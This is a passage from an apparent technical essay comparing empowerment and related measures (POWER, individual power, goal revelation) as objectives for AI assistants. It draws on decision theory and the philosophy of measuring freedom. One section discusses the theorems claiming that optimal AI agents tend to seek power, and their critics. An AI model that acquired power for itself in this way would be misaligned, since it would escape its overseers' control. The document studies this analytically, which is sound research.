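Other priors besides a uniform one over single outcomes also produce this ranking. People often have goals that several outcomes would satisfy, such as any soft light. If every set of outcomes is equally likely to be the goal, an option that reaches K outcomes can satisfy it with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴷ. That is 99.998% for the panel and 99.6% for the course. The panel still ranks first, but the difference would justify paying almost nothing extra for it. Ranking by count depends on treating all outcomes alike, and many priors do that but differ in how much better they make the higher-ranked option.

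### Kreps's theorem on flexibility

Economists had a more general result decades before anyone proposed empowerment. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. For example, someone might choose a restaurant menu today for a dinner several months away.

The theorem starts with a finite list of items and a person who can rank all the possible menus consistently. It needs two further conditions. First, a menu is at least as good as any shorter menu made from its items. Second, if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference to the person, adding the same dishes still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that the person then ranks menus as if by the formula

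V(menu) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where the maximum is over the items b on the menu.

Each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and U(b, s) is how much they would like item b if they had taste s. The person acts as if they will learn their taste before dinner and then order the best dish for it. Someone who already knew their taste would judge each menu by its best dish, so they would never think two menus combined were better than both of the originals. A person who prefers the combined menu to either menu alone therefore acts as if they are unsure what they will want.

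Ranking menus by length satisfies both conditions. An assistant that counts its user's options therefore ranks menus as if it had a list of tastes the user might have, with a weight on each. The designer need not believe in this list, but to defend the ranking as good for the user, they need some reason to care about the options, and the user's possible tastes are the obvious one.

The theorem doesn't identify the list. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show that for a menu with up to three items, two lists with no taste in common both produce the ranking by length. It is easy to construct such a pair. On one list, there are three possible tastes, and each values one dish at 1 and the other two at 0. On the other, each taste ranks all three dishes and values them at 3, 2 and 1:

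- fish, then stew, then pasta
- pasta, then fish, then stew
- stew, then pasta, then fish

Menus of one, two and three dishes score 1, 2 and 3 with the single-minded tastes, and 6, 8 and 9 with the full rankings. The menus are in the same order either way, so no choice among them could show which list is right.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between pasta and stew, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and pasta. Someone with the single-minded tastes gains nothing, because for each taste an existing item is at least as good. Under the other list, the person might prefer pasta, then fish, then stew, and would then gain from the new coin toss, so the two lists lead to different predictions. If every possible taste also follows the standard rules for valuing lotteries, the person's choices determine an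 essentially unique list. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed, in a correction with the same title, that two of the original paper's three representations needed stronger axioms.

For empowerment, Kreps's theorem gives a broader but weaker conclusion than the derivation from counts. It shows that some list of possible tastes would produce the ranking, but not which one. If each goal is a single outcome, as in the derivation, the weights must be equal, because all one-item menus rank equally. In every version, someone has to decide what counts as one item before counting the items on a menu.

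### POWER and its critics

Alexander Turner and colleagues defined a measure called POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a paper about whether AI agents would tend to acquire power for themselves. POWER replaces the random goal with a random reward function R, which assigns a value to every state. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)],

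where V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

If the agent chooses once among K outcomes and the chosen outcome lasts forever, POWER is the average value of the best outcome. Suppose the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. The average best value is then K/(K + 1), which is 0.94 for the panel's sixteen scenes and 0.89 for the course's eight occupations. POWER therefore ranks the panel above the course, as empowerment does.

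The ranking depends on the distribution of rewards, even when the panel, the course and the person's abilities stay the same. If the values of occupations range from 0 to 1.1 instead, the course scores 0.98 and moves ahead of the panel. If they range from 0 to 10, it scores 8.9.

Oberman (2026) calls such a prior "the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems" in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, an analysis of AI systems that can only give advice. Oberman credits the objection to David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, who argue that the distribution produces the theorems' conclusions. For predictions of what an AI will do, this is a factual problem, because designers don't choose an AI's goals by drawing rewards at random. When someone uses the same average to decide what is good for a person, the distribution also determines how much each part of that person's life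 counts.

Oberman's own approach avoids a prior by ranking one situation above another only if it is at least as good for every possible reward. This leaves the panel and the course unranked, since each can lead to outcomes that the other can't. To get a single number, Oberman uses the value of what the person initially wanted, information that empowerment was not supposed to need.

### When outcomes are uncertain

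Empowerment no longer exactly matches attainable goals when chance affects the outcome. On the earlier faulty panel, which lights either the chosen scene or the next one, a person gets the scene they want half the time and has 3 bits of empowerment.

On a second faulty panel, each button lights its own scene 60% of the time and otherwise one of the other fifteen at random. The person gets the scene they want more often than with the first panel, but empowerment falls to 1.47 bits. A user who just wants the right lighting should prefer the second panel, while an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the first.

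Empowerment depends on how much the outcome reveals about which button was pressed. On the first panel, even a mistake narrows the possibilities to two buttons, while on the second it could have come from almost any button. Someone trying to send a message through the lighting would prefer the first panel, because a receiver can allow for its predictable errors.

Heitzig and Potham prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a limited connection remains. They consider a single choice by a fully rational person, with one possible goal for each outcome. The person always picks the action most likely to produce the outcome they want, so their chance of attaining outcome s is max P(s|a), the highest probability that any action a gives it. Let Z be the sum of these chances over all outcomes. If the exponent z in individual power is 1, individual power is log₂ Z, and

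empowerment ≤ log₂ Z.

Dividing each outcome's best chance by Z gives a probability distribution q. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as q does. The relative entropy from q to an action's results, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is therefore at most log₂ Z. Mutual information is the average relative entropy from the overall mix of results to each action's results. That mix gives the smallest possible average, and using q in its place gives at most log₂ Z, so the mutual information is at most log₂ Z for every pattern of behaviour, including the one that defines empowerment.

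It follows that, with N possible outcomes, someone with E bits of empowerment has an average chance of at least 2ᴱ/N of attaining a randomly chosen one. This lower bound is 50% for the first faulty panel, which is exactly the person's chance, but only 17% for the second, where the person's actual chance is 60%. The guarantee counts in favour of empowerment, but the way states are grouped still determines which goals the average treats as equally likely.

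The bound needs all of these conditions. When z is greater than 1, as the axioms behind individual power require, Heitzig and Potham have to subtract a penalty for randomness from empowerment before the inequality holds. With z = 2, the first faulty panel gives 2 bits of individual power, less than its 3 bits of empowerment. The inequality can also fail when people make mistakes. On a working panel, someone with a reliability of b = 3 gets the scene they want about 57% of the time. Even with z = 1, they have only 3.2 bits of individual power, while empowerment remains at 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for choices that unfold over many steps, but they don't prove it.

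### Interfaces that deliver the wrong goal

Even without chance, treating a reachable outcome as an attainable goal assumes that the person knows which action leads where. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show what can happen when the person doesn't know this, using a quantity called goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens, and it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.

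In their example, the person has one of two equally likely goals. A working interface delivers the person's goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. An observer learns the goal (1 bit) when the interface succeeds and nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose someone swaps the wiring, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, and the person keeps acting as before. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal 90% of the time, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of getting what they want has fallen from 90% to zero. If each goal has its own button, empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, because the calculation doesn't use the labels on the buttons.

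The same thing happens for any number of goals if the new wiring sends every goal to a wrong one. An assistant that maximises goal revelation can't distinguish such an interface from a working one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found a one-step version, in which shuffling the keys of an assistive interface leaves the information from commands to results unchanged. Those researchers added to their objective a term that relies on people giving more erratic commands when an interface feels unintuitive. Individual power avoids the problem more directly, because it measures whether the person attains the goal they were pursuing.

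A person who discovers the swap can press the other button, and with lighting they would probably discover it in a day or two. The result matters more when the person has little chance to learn, as when a student picks a course because of a misleading description and finds out only after three months where it leads. A designer could restrict the action set to actions whose results the person understands, but that requires modeling what the person believes as well as what they can do.

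Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that attaining goals guarantees some goal revelation when no outcome satisfies two goals. Their lower limit on goal revelation rises with individual power. In the example, it is 0.53 bits for the working interface and zero after the swap. Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, so people who reliably attain many different goals must have substantial empowerment. But people could have substantial empowerment and still be unable to attain any of their goals.

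### Rewards that vary evenly, and rewards that don't

Ji and colleagues ask whether empowerment guarantees that an agent can adapt if it will learn only later what is rewarding. The agent has a set of plans, which can respond to events along the way. After it learns the reward for each state, it picks the plan with the highest expected reward. Their measure of adaptability, J, is the average reward it then gets.

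The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states. The reward for each state comes from a separate bell curve centred on zero, and all the curves have the same width. No state matters more than any other, and knowing the value of one gives no clue to the value of another. An agent stuck with a single plan would average zero. If the choice of plan carries information I into the later state, then

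J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The right-hand side is roughly half of I, measured in natural-logarithm units (one bit is about 0.69 of these). The agent's empowerment equals the information carried by the best set of plans, so high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt, even when outcomes are uncertain.

A state with more empowerment isn't necessarily the better one. In one example, an agent in one state can reliably reach either of two places. In another state it can aim at any of three places, but often ends up in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher in the first state, but the average reward after adapting is higher in the second. Empowerment gives the strongest guarantee about this reward in worlds where an agent has firm control over a few distinct outcomes, and the guarantee becomes looser as the number of outcomes grows.

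The guaranteed lower limit on J shrinks when rewards vary more in some directions than others, where a direction is a way of trading time in some states for time in others. Ji and colleagues show that the limit is multiplied by the square root of the smallest variance in any direction, so it is zero if there is even one direction in which rewards don't vary. They also construct worlds where the choice among K plans carries information proportional to log K, which can be arbitrarily large, but J is exactly zero because the plans differ only in ways that never affect the reward.

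For example, the lighting panel gives 4 bits of control to someone who cares only about their occupation, but they do equally well whichever button they press.

The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds. As described earlier, a person in such a world can have unlimited empowerment among positions of almost equal value. The theorem for finite worlds excludes this by assuming that each state's reward is independent of its neighbours'. That assumption is unrealistic for most things people care about. For example, someone who likes a lamp at 41% brightness will almost certainly like it at 42%.

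### Whether the prior only expresses ignorance

A defender of empowerment can accept all of this and reply that a uniform prior isn't a value judgment, because the designer doesn't know what the person wants and equal weights are an honest way to express that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe their goal prior as a designer's or observer's ignorance of which goal a person holds. To use unequal weights, the designer would have to claim some knowledge of the person, and a wrong claim could do more harm than making no claim.

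The reply is convincing when the possible goals are of the same kind. If two panels offer different numbers of similar scenes, and nobody knows the person's taste in lighting, it is reasonable to think the larger panel is more likely to include a scene they want. The reply is much less convincing when the goals are of different kinds. When a designer merges the sixteen scenes into four levels of brightness, the chance that the person wants a lighting goal falls from two thirds to one third. The designer has learned nothing about the person, so ignorance can't justify both figures, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

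Ji and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. Their reward prior gives each state a baseline weight and sets the variance of the state's reward to one divided by that weight. Their example has two states, each with a weight of one half and a variance of 2. If a designer splits both states in half, each of the four new states has a weight of one quarter and a variance of 4. If a plan divides its time equally between the two halves of each original state, its total reward has the same distribution as before. With a fixed variance for every state, the split would have halved the variance of the total.

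This works because both states split in the same way. Suppose the designer splits only the first state and gives the three resulting states equal weights. If a plan spends a share p₁ of its time in the first original state and p₂ in the second, the variance of its reward changes from 2p₁² + 2p₂² to 1.5p₁² + 3p₂². The second state now matters more than the first, although only the description has changed. The designer can prevent this by giving the two halves a quarter each and the other state one half. But the prior is then no longer uniform over the new states, and its weights depend on which grouping the designer regarded as the original.

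Another way to defend counting is to deny that it uses a prior. Individual power adds up the goals in its list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a robot computing it needs no belief about which goal the person has. They also show that, for a fixed list, individual power gives the same ranking as the probability of success under a uniform prior, with success defined by raising each chance to the power z. Both descriptions lead to the same actions, so an objection to the weights in one also applies to the other.

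Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the prior to be the frequency with which people in some population pursue each goal. Using such data could help, because the prior would then be a factual estimate and would no longer depend on how finely a designer divides the lighting. But it would only estimate how likely each goal is, and a good decision also depends on how much each goal matters to someone who has it. Even if lighting goals are twice as likely as career goals, the course would be the better option if each career goal mattered three times as much.

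Kreps's formula contains the same ambiguity. If a taste becomes twice as likely but satisfying it becomes half as important, each term in the sum stays the same, and so does every choice among menus. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, objects that existing models of this kind can't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. Equal weights in a count could therefore mean that all goals are equally likely and equally important, or that career goals are half as likely and twice as important. A designer who appeals to ignorance about likelihood still has to explain why all goals should be equally important, or why differences in importance should offset differences in likelihood.

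With more evidence about a person, the probability of each taste can be separated from how strongly the person would feel it. Sadowski does this by examining how choices among menus change with the information a person has. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine choices among menus with data on what people later pick from them. If people correctly anticipate their later choices, the combined data identify both the probability and the strength of each taste.

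An assistant could use such evidence to replace the uniform prior. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could start with no information about a person's goals, update a prior as it observes the person, and weight the goals in individual power accordingly. They describe this as a middle ground between an AI that only empowers people and one that tries to learn and serve their actual goals. As the AI relies more on what it learns, its rankings depend less on how a designer listed the goals and more on inferences about what the person wants, which can be wrong.

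## The older dispute over measuring freedom

Weighing an occupation against a lighting scene raises an old problem. Long before anyone proposed empowerment as a goal for machines, political philosophers and economists argued about whether you can say how free a person is without judging the value of what they are free to do.

Isaiah Berlin thought any measurement of freedom would be rough. In a footnote to the 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he wrote that a person's freedom seems to depend partly on how many possibilities are open to them, but that counting these can only be "impressionistic", because possibilities of action aren't separate objects like apples. For example, a walk in the park could count as one possibility, or as several hundred if each route is counted separately. Berlin wrote that freedom also seems to depend on how hard each possibility is to realise, how far other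 people deliberately open or close it, and how important it is to the person and their society, so even a perfect count would measure only part of it.

Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's wrong with negative liberty*, compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religious practice but had few traffic lights. A London driver might stop at ten red lights a day, while most Londoners went to a religious service once a week at most. If every prevented act counts once, Albania looks like the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd, since religion is central to many people's lives and a wait at the lights is trivial. He concluded that we can't judge how free people are without judging which of their purposes are significant.

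### Three axioms that force a count

Economists approached the question by asking which rules a ranking of freedom should obey. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered sets of options from which a person will pick one, and proposed three axioms:

- **No choice:** any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- **More choice:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
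- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three is a simple count of options.

An example shows why. One person can choose between two careers, nurse and electrician, and another can choose among three dim lighting scenes, A, B and C. By the no-choice axiom, {nurse} ties with {A}. Adding "electrician" to both keeps the tie, so {nurse, electrician} ties with {A, electrician}. By the same axiom, {electrician} ties with {B}, and adding scene A to both means {A, electrician} ties with {A, B}. Two careers therefore tie with two dim scenes. By the more-choice axiom, {B, C} beats {B}, and adding scene A to both means {A, B, C} beats {A, B}. Three dim scenes therefore offer more freedom than two careers.

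The same steps work for sets of any size. Swapping one option for another never changes a set's ranking, and enough swaps will turn any set into any other set of the same size. Removing an option always makes a set worse.

When chance plays no role and the options are distinct outcomes, empowerment satisfies all three axioms. One reachable outcome scores 0 bits, two score 1 bit, and adding the same new outcome to two sets leaves the larger one larger. Anyone who denies that the lighting panel offers more freedom than the three-month course must therefore reject at least one axiom. The theorem gives no reason to prefer bits to a plain count, because both rank sets in the same order.

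Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result naive. Their axioms rank the set of a blue car and a train equal to the set of a blue car and a red car, but Garnett (2015) reports in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* that they noted the first set seems to offer more freedom of choice.

### Sen's three bad options

The economist Amartya Sen objected that on this ranking, three options that a person considers bad, awful and gruesome offer as much freedom as three that they consider excellent. Empowerment also scores the two sets equally, at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Sen's objection also counts against the no-choice axiom, because someone who can only do what they would have chosen anyway seems better placed than someone who can only do what they dread.

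Sen concluded that a measure of freedom has to depend on people's preferences, but it isn't obvious how. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, distinguishes methods by how many preferences they use. A method that uses none counts the options. A method that uses a single known preference rates each set of options by its best one, so being forced to take your favourite dish is as good as choosing it from a menu of a hundred. That answers Sen's objection but leaves freedom with no value of its own. Foster's "effective freedom" uses several preferences that the person might have or come to have. The value judgment is then in the list of preferences, as it was in Kreps's theorem on flexibility.

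A defender of counting can reply that Sen's two people are equally free, but one is worse off. This is a coherent way to use the word "free", but an assistant that treats a count as its goal would still be indifferent between giving its user three gruesome options and three excellent ones.

### Suppes and entropy

In 1996 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed measuring freedom by entropy, the quantity Shannon used to define channel capacity. Entropy requires a probability for each option, and assigning those probabilities involves a value judgment.

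If all the probabilities are equal, K options have an entropy of log₂ K bits, which gives the same ranking as a simple count. If the probabilities describe how often the person picks each option, indecisive people score higher. A believer who would never miss a service has zero bits of entropy in the choice between attending and staying at home, so a ban on services would not lower their score. A driver who turns left or right at random has 1 bit, which a no-left-turn sign would reduce to zero. Entropy therefore gives religion even less weight in Taylor's comparison than a count does.

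Basing the probabilities on other people's choices avoids this result, but it matters whose choices are used, as it did for learning the action set. A religious minority would have little measured freedom to lose if the probabilities came from the whole country, and much more if they came from its own members.

Empowerment avoids choosing probabilities by taking the maximum, but in a world without chance that leads back to Pattanaik and Xu's count.

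Entropy doesn't solve the problem of the cars either. At even odds, a choice between a blue car and a red car has 1 bit of entropy, the same as a choice between a blue car and a train.

### Measures of variety

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe addressed variety directly in a 2002 theory of diversity. They describe each option by its attributes and give each attribute a weight. The diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has:

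v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every attribute A that some option in S has.

An attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose "car" and "train" each have a weight of 3, and each particular vehicle has a further weight of 1 for whatever is unique to it. Any one vehicle scores 4. The blue and red cars together score 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while the blue car and the train score 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, which matches most people's judgment. But if the train is also blue, and "blue" and "red" have the weights of 3 instead of "car" and "train", the two cars score 8 and the blue car and the train score 5.

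The value judgment is now in the list of attributes and their weights. Suppose the panel's sixteen scenes fall into four levels of brightness, with four scenes at each. Each exact scene has weight a, each level of brightness has weight b, and each occupation has weight a + b, so that no single option outweighs any other. The panel then scores 16a + 4b and the three-month course scores 8a + 8b. The course ranks first if the level of brightness matters more than twice as much as the exact scene (b > 2a).

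Giving every conceivable attribute the same weight is still a choice of weights. If every group of options counts as sharing an attribute, the ranking becomes a simple count, as it did when every set of outcomes was equally likely to be the person's goal.

Other researchers start from distances between options. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared the ranges that sets of options cover, and needed further rules for cases where the range and the number of options conflict. Martin van Hees (2004) found that, when diversity is built into a measure of freedom, requirements that look reasonable individually can be impossible to combine.

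Variety conflicts with independence even without the no-choice axiom. Suppose that, of two pairs, the one whose options differ more always offers more freedom. A train and a blue car then rank above a red car and a blue car, so by independence a train alone must rank above a red car alone. But a red car and a tram rank above a train and a tram, so a red car alone must also rank above a train alone. These conclusions contradict each other, so rewarding variety in this way requires giving up independence.

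Even if people agree on the distances, the ranking also depends on whether they add or average them. Suppose any two scenes are 1 unit apart and any two occupations are 3 units apart. The panel has 120 pairs of scenes and the course has 28 pairs of occupations, so the panel leads by 120 to 84 if the distances are added, but the course leads by 3 to 1 if they are averaged. Averaging can also lower a person's measured freedom when they gain an option, for example when someone who has a car and a train gets a second car.

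Garnett argues, much as Watanabe did, that judgments of variety depend on how people classify things. Garnett adds that people classify actions according to their practical interests. Someone who grouped jobs by initial letter instead of by the work involved would put a baseball pitcher with a poet rather than with a shortstop.

These judgments can still be less controversial than judgments about which options are good. In one of Garnett's examples, people who disagree profoundly about abortion can agree that contraception and abortion differ more from each other than two packets of contraceptives do. A designer who gives more weight to variety is making a value judgment, but nearly all users may share it.

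### Carter's case for leaving value out

Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, has defended a measure without such weights since *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He distinguishes the specific value of a freedom, which depends on what it lets someone do, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter 2021), an interview about this work, he argues that if freedom had only specific value, nobody would need to talk about how much freedom people have, and they could instead talk about the value of particular freedoms, as Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka recommended. If the amount of freedom matters in itself, a measure of that amount can't depend on the value of particular options.

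Garnett, drawing partly on Carter's work, lists several good reasons to think the amount of freedom does matter. Whoever judges which options are worthwhile may be wrong. People test their own beliefs by seeing others live differently, and everyone can benefit from what those others discover. Acting on your own judgment may also be part of a good life, and it seems unfair to coerce people for reasons they reasonably reject.

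To answer Berlin's worry about counting, Carter identifies actions by where and when they happen, and measures the physical extent of the changes a person could make. A walk in the park takes place in the same space and time however someone describes it. Carter adds up the combinations of actions that a person could carry out together, rather than simply counting actions, and allows for how likely others are to prevent those combinations.

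Measuring freedom by physical extent also suggests a reply to Taylor. A red light keeps a driver out of one junction for a minute. A state enforcing a ban on religion has to close buildings, break up meetings and imprison people who persist, and prisoners can do very little. Albania may therefore count as less free without any judgment about the importance of religion. But the reply depends on how the state enforces the ban. Preventing a short daily prayer could restrict far less movement than closing a motorway, and many people would still regard it as the greater loss of freedom.

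Carter hoped that physical extent would also account for most of the value of variety. A choice among twenty-one washing powders needn't give three times as much freedom as a choice among seven. The first powder already lets you wash your clothes, and each extra brand adds little more than the act of taking a different box off the shelf.

Matthew Kramer pointed out that this doesn't fit Carter's own formula. The formula adds up combinations of actions, so washing clothes counts once with buying one brand and again with buying another. Carter conceded that the formula was probably at fault. Garnett, citing van Hees for a related point, adds a problem that a better formula wouldn't fix. A list of fifty different wines offers more variety than a list of fifty merlots, although drinking any of them has much the same physical effects.

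The economist Robert Sugden objected in 2003 that a biologist or an artist would measure changes to the world differently from a physicist, and asked why anyone should give priority to physics. Whoever designs a measure has to decide in advance what counts as a difference, so the measure will miss some of what an original person might want to do. Sugden concluded that nobody can measure opportunity in a way that does justice to individuality.

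In reply, Carter distinguishes three properties a concept can have. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't favour one ethical position over others. It is value-independent if people can justify the definition without appealing to ethics. Carter claims only that the measure of overall freedom should be value-free, and accepts that the reasons for using physical extent may be ethical. Garnett thinks Sugden had a stronger objection in mind, that valuing originality requires an impossible degree of neutrality. But Garnett also thinks that our reasons for valuing opportunity can help us decide which measure to use. That seems right, though it means the choice of a measure depends on an argument about values.

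### Kramer's partly evaluative measure

In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer also starts from physical extent, but multiplies it by factors that reflect how valuable particular freedoms are. A ban on prayer can count for more than a road closure even if it prevents less movement. Kramer accepts that people make mistakes about value, which is one reason to care about freedom in general. But people are often right, so the risk of error is no reason to ignore every such judgment.

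Kramer limits the factors to values that freedom as such helps promote or is part of. Carter replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because the factors still measure the value of being free to do one particular thing rather than another. Two people could therefore have equally extensive freedom, yet one would count as freer on Kramer's measure because that person's options were better.

A further difficulty is that if harmful freedoms had negative weights, a government could make people freer just by banning them. Kramer avoids this by treating each freedom as either valuable or not, without a separate category for harmful ones. The freedom to do something terrible then counts the same as the freedom to do something pointless, which is awkward for a measure meant to reflect value.

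Garnett proposes combining the specific value, variety and number of options. Number is included because judgments of variety may be mistaken too, although it seems to matter very little in some cases, such as whether a fridge holds fifty identical cans of Coke or five hundred. The weight each part gets depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which Garnett thinks philosophical argument can in principle settle. This approach is reasonable, but a designer who adopted it would have to take a position on how strong those reasons are.

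### What applies to a measure in bits

Berlin's and Sugden's objections apply to empowerment with little change, because someone has to choose how to group states before counting outcomes. Carter's replies mostly don't apply, because they depend on physical extent, whereas a measure in bits counts moving a pebble and emptying a reservoir as one outcome each.

The logarithm can make empowerment look more like Carter's measure than it is. Tripling the number of washing powders from seven to twenty-one raises empowerment only from 2.81 bits to 4.39. But a twenty-second option adds just 0.07 bits whether it is another powder or the person's first chance to train as a nurse. Carter wanted extra powders to add little because they are so similar, while the logarithm reduces the contribution of every extra option.

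Pattanaik and Xu's theorem doesn't apply directly when actions have uncertain results, because empowerment can then break the independence axiom. Suppose action A always leads to outcome 1, action B always leads to outcome 2, and action C leads to either with equal probability. A person who can take only one action, whether B or C, has zero bits of empowerment. Adding A raises this to 1 bit for someone who has B, but to only 0.32 bits for someone who has C, because the results of A and C overlap.

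Empowerment therefore increases with a kind of variety, but it treats two actions as similar only to the extent that their results could be confused. A blue car and a red car are easy to tell apart, so they count as much as a car and a train. *Measuring specific freedom* (Braham, 2006) treats chance differently, measuring the freedom to do a particular thing as a conditional probability of success. This is closer to individual power than to empowerment, and it leaves open how to weight one freedom against another.

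Carter also complains that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms mix up freedom, choice and freedom of choice. On this distinction, empowerment seems to measure choice, because someone with only one possible course of action scores zero bits, however much that action would let them do. Empowerment also ignores who or what restricts a person, so a broken leg and a locked door can lower it equally. The tradition Carter defends is about obstacles that other people impose.

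For that reason, some arguments for neutrality are weaker when applied to an assistant. The argument about coercion concerns what a state may force its citizens to do, so it applies less to an assistant that someone has chosen and can switch off. The argument from error applies fully, since an assistant can be wrong about what is good for its user. But it supports keeping different kinds of options open more than keeping many similar ones. For example, if someone mistakenly thinks a blue car is the best way to travel, having the option of a train protects them more than having the option of a red car.

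Carter also agrees that freedom has specific value, meaning that it matters which particular things people are free to do, but wants to assess this separately from how free they are. A government can consult a measure of freedom and then consider health, education and religion. An assistant whose only goal is to maximise empowerment has no second step, so whatever the measure leaves out has no effect on what it does.

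## How often rankings disagree, and the settings used so far

An assistant that only maximises empowerment will act on whichever option its settings rank first, so it matters how often reasonable settings disagree. Three horizons, two action sets and two state groupings give twelve settings for the lighting panel and the training course. Each result below names the option with more empowerment, followed by the two scores in bits:

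| Buttons counted | What counts as a different outcome | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | Every difference | Panel, 4 to 1 | Panel, 4 to 3 | Course, 5 to 4 |
| Four known | Every difference | Panel, 2 to 1 | Course, 3 to 2 | Course, 5 to 2 |
| All sixteen | Occupation only | Course, 1 to 0 | Course, 3 to 0 | Course, 5 to 0 |
| Four known | Occupation only | Course, 1 to 0 | Course, 3 to 0 | Course, 5 to 0 |

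The panel scores higher in 3 settings and the course in 9. With a three-month horizon, all sixteen buttons and every difference counted, the panel scores one bit higher. The course scores higher if we change just one of these settings, by lengthening the horizon to five months, counting only the four known buttons, or grouping by occupation.

In the whole table, 24 pairs of settings differ in just one choice, and 8 of those pairs produce different winners. Changing the grouping reverses the ranking in 3 of 6 pairs, changing the horizon in 4 of 12, and changing the buttons in 1 of 6.

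The course's wins in 9 of 12 settings are not strong support for it, because the choice of which settings to list can decide the result. If the table also included a "lighting only" grouping, the panel would win all six new settings and the count would be tied at nine each.

### A simulation of three measures

The panel and the course are meant to illustrate reversals, so they can't show how common reversals are. A 2026 simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gives some idea of how often different measures of a person's power disagree.

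They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome is also a possible goal. The probabilities linking actions to outcomes are random. The person acts once, choosing whichever action is most likely to achieve their goal.

The researchers scored each state by its empowerment and by its goal revelation, which is how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal. They also calculated the lower bound that individual power sets on goal revelation. This bound ranks states in the same order as individual power does.

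Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and their rank correlation was 0.75. This correlation is the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.75 means they disagree about one pair in eight. Empowerment and the floor had a correlation of 0.58, so they disagree about roughly one pair in five.

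Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the 57.8% agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. Disagreements about the best state also tended to be small, since on average the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the toy worlds grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. It might be lower still in a person's life, which has far more outcomes and actions, but three sizes of toy world are weak evidence for that.

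The simulation also leaves out the worst cases. It has no useless switches to inflate empowerment, because every outcome is something the person might want, and it has no interface that delivers the wrong goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding either problem could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero.

This simulation compares different measures, not different settings of one measure. Every score uses a one-step horizon, the same eight actions and the same five outcomes. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a longer horizon or a different grouping would reverse a ranking by empowerment.

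### What the builders chose

Researchers who build assistants have had to pick settings, and the amount of computation required has strongly influenced their choices. For their 2020 assistant, Du and colleagues used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. They sampled 1,000 trajectories and counted the different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. For their simulated spacecraft, they needed a measure fast enough to train alongside real players, so they ran ten random trajectories and measured how widely the final positions varied.

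Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed an assistant that maximises the number of states another agent can reach. They counted states because the other agent's goals are often hard to learn. They tested the assistant in three environments where the other agent's success depended on the assistant's help.

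Later systems mostly use effective empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applies it to simulated people, including cooks in the video game Overcooked, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies it to programmers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies how an assistant that helps one person affects a bystander. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures AI agents' own empowerment to test how capable they are.

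| Work | Horizon | Actions scored | What counts as a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Fixed number of steps | Sampled sequences of moves | Final arrangements on the grid; spread of final positions for the spacecraft |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Random time, set by a discount factor | The simulated person's current action | Differences a neural network learns |
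| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | Discount factor of zero | The text a person would type next | Every difference in the text |
| Song and colleagues | Random time, set by a discount factor | The AI agent's current action | Differences in a numerical summary of the text |
| *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* | Three steps | The first move, with random moves after it | The person's final position |

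### Scoring one action at a time

Every system in the table except Du and colleagues' assistant scores only the current action, or the next piece of text, instead of a plan. This makes the calculation much easier but can reverse a ranking.

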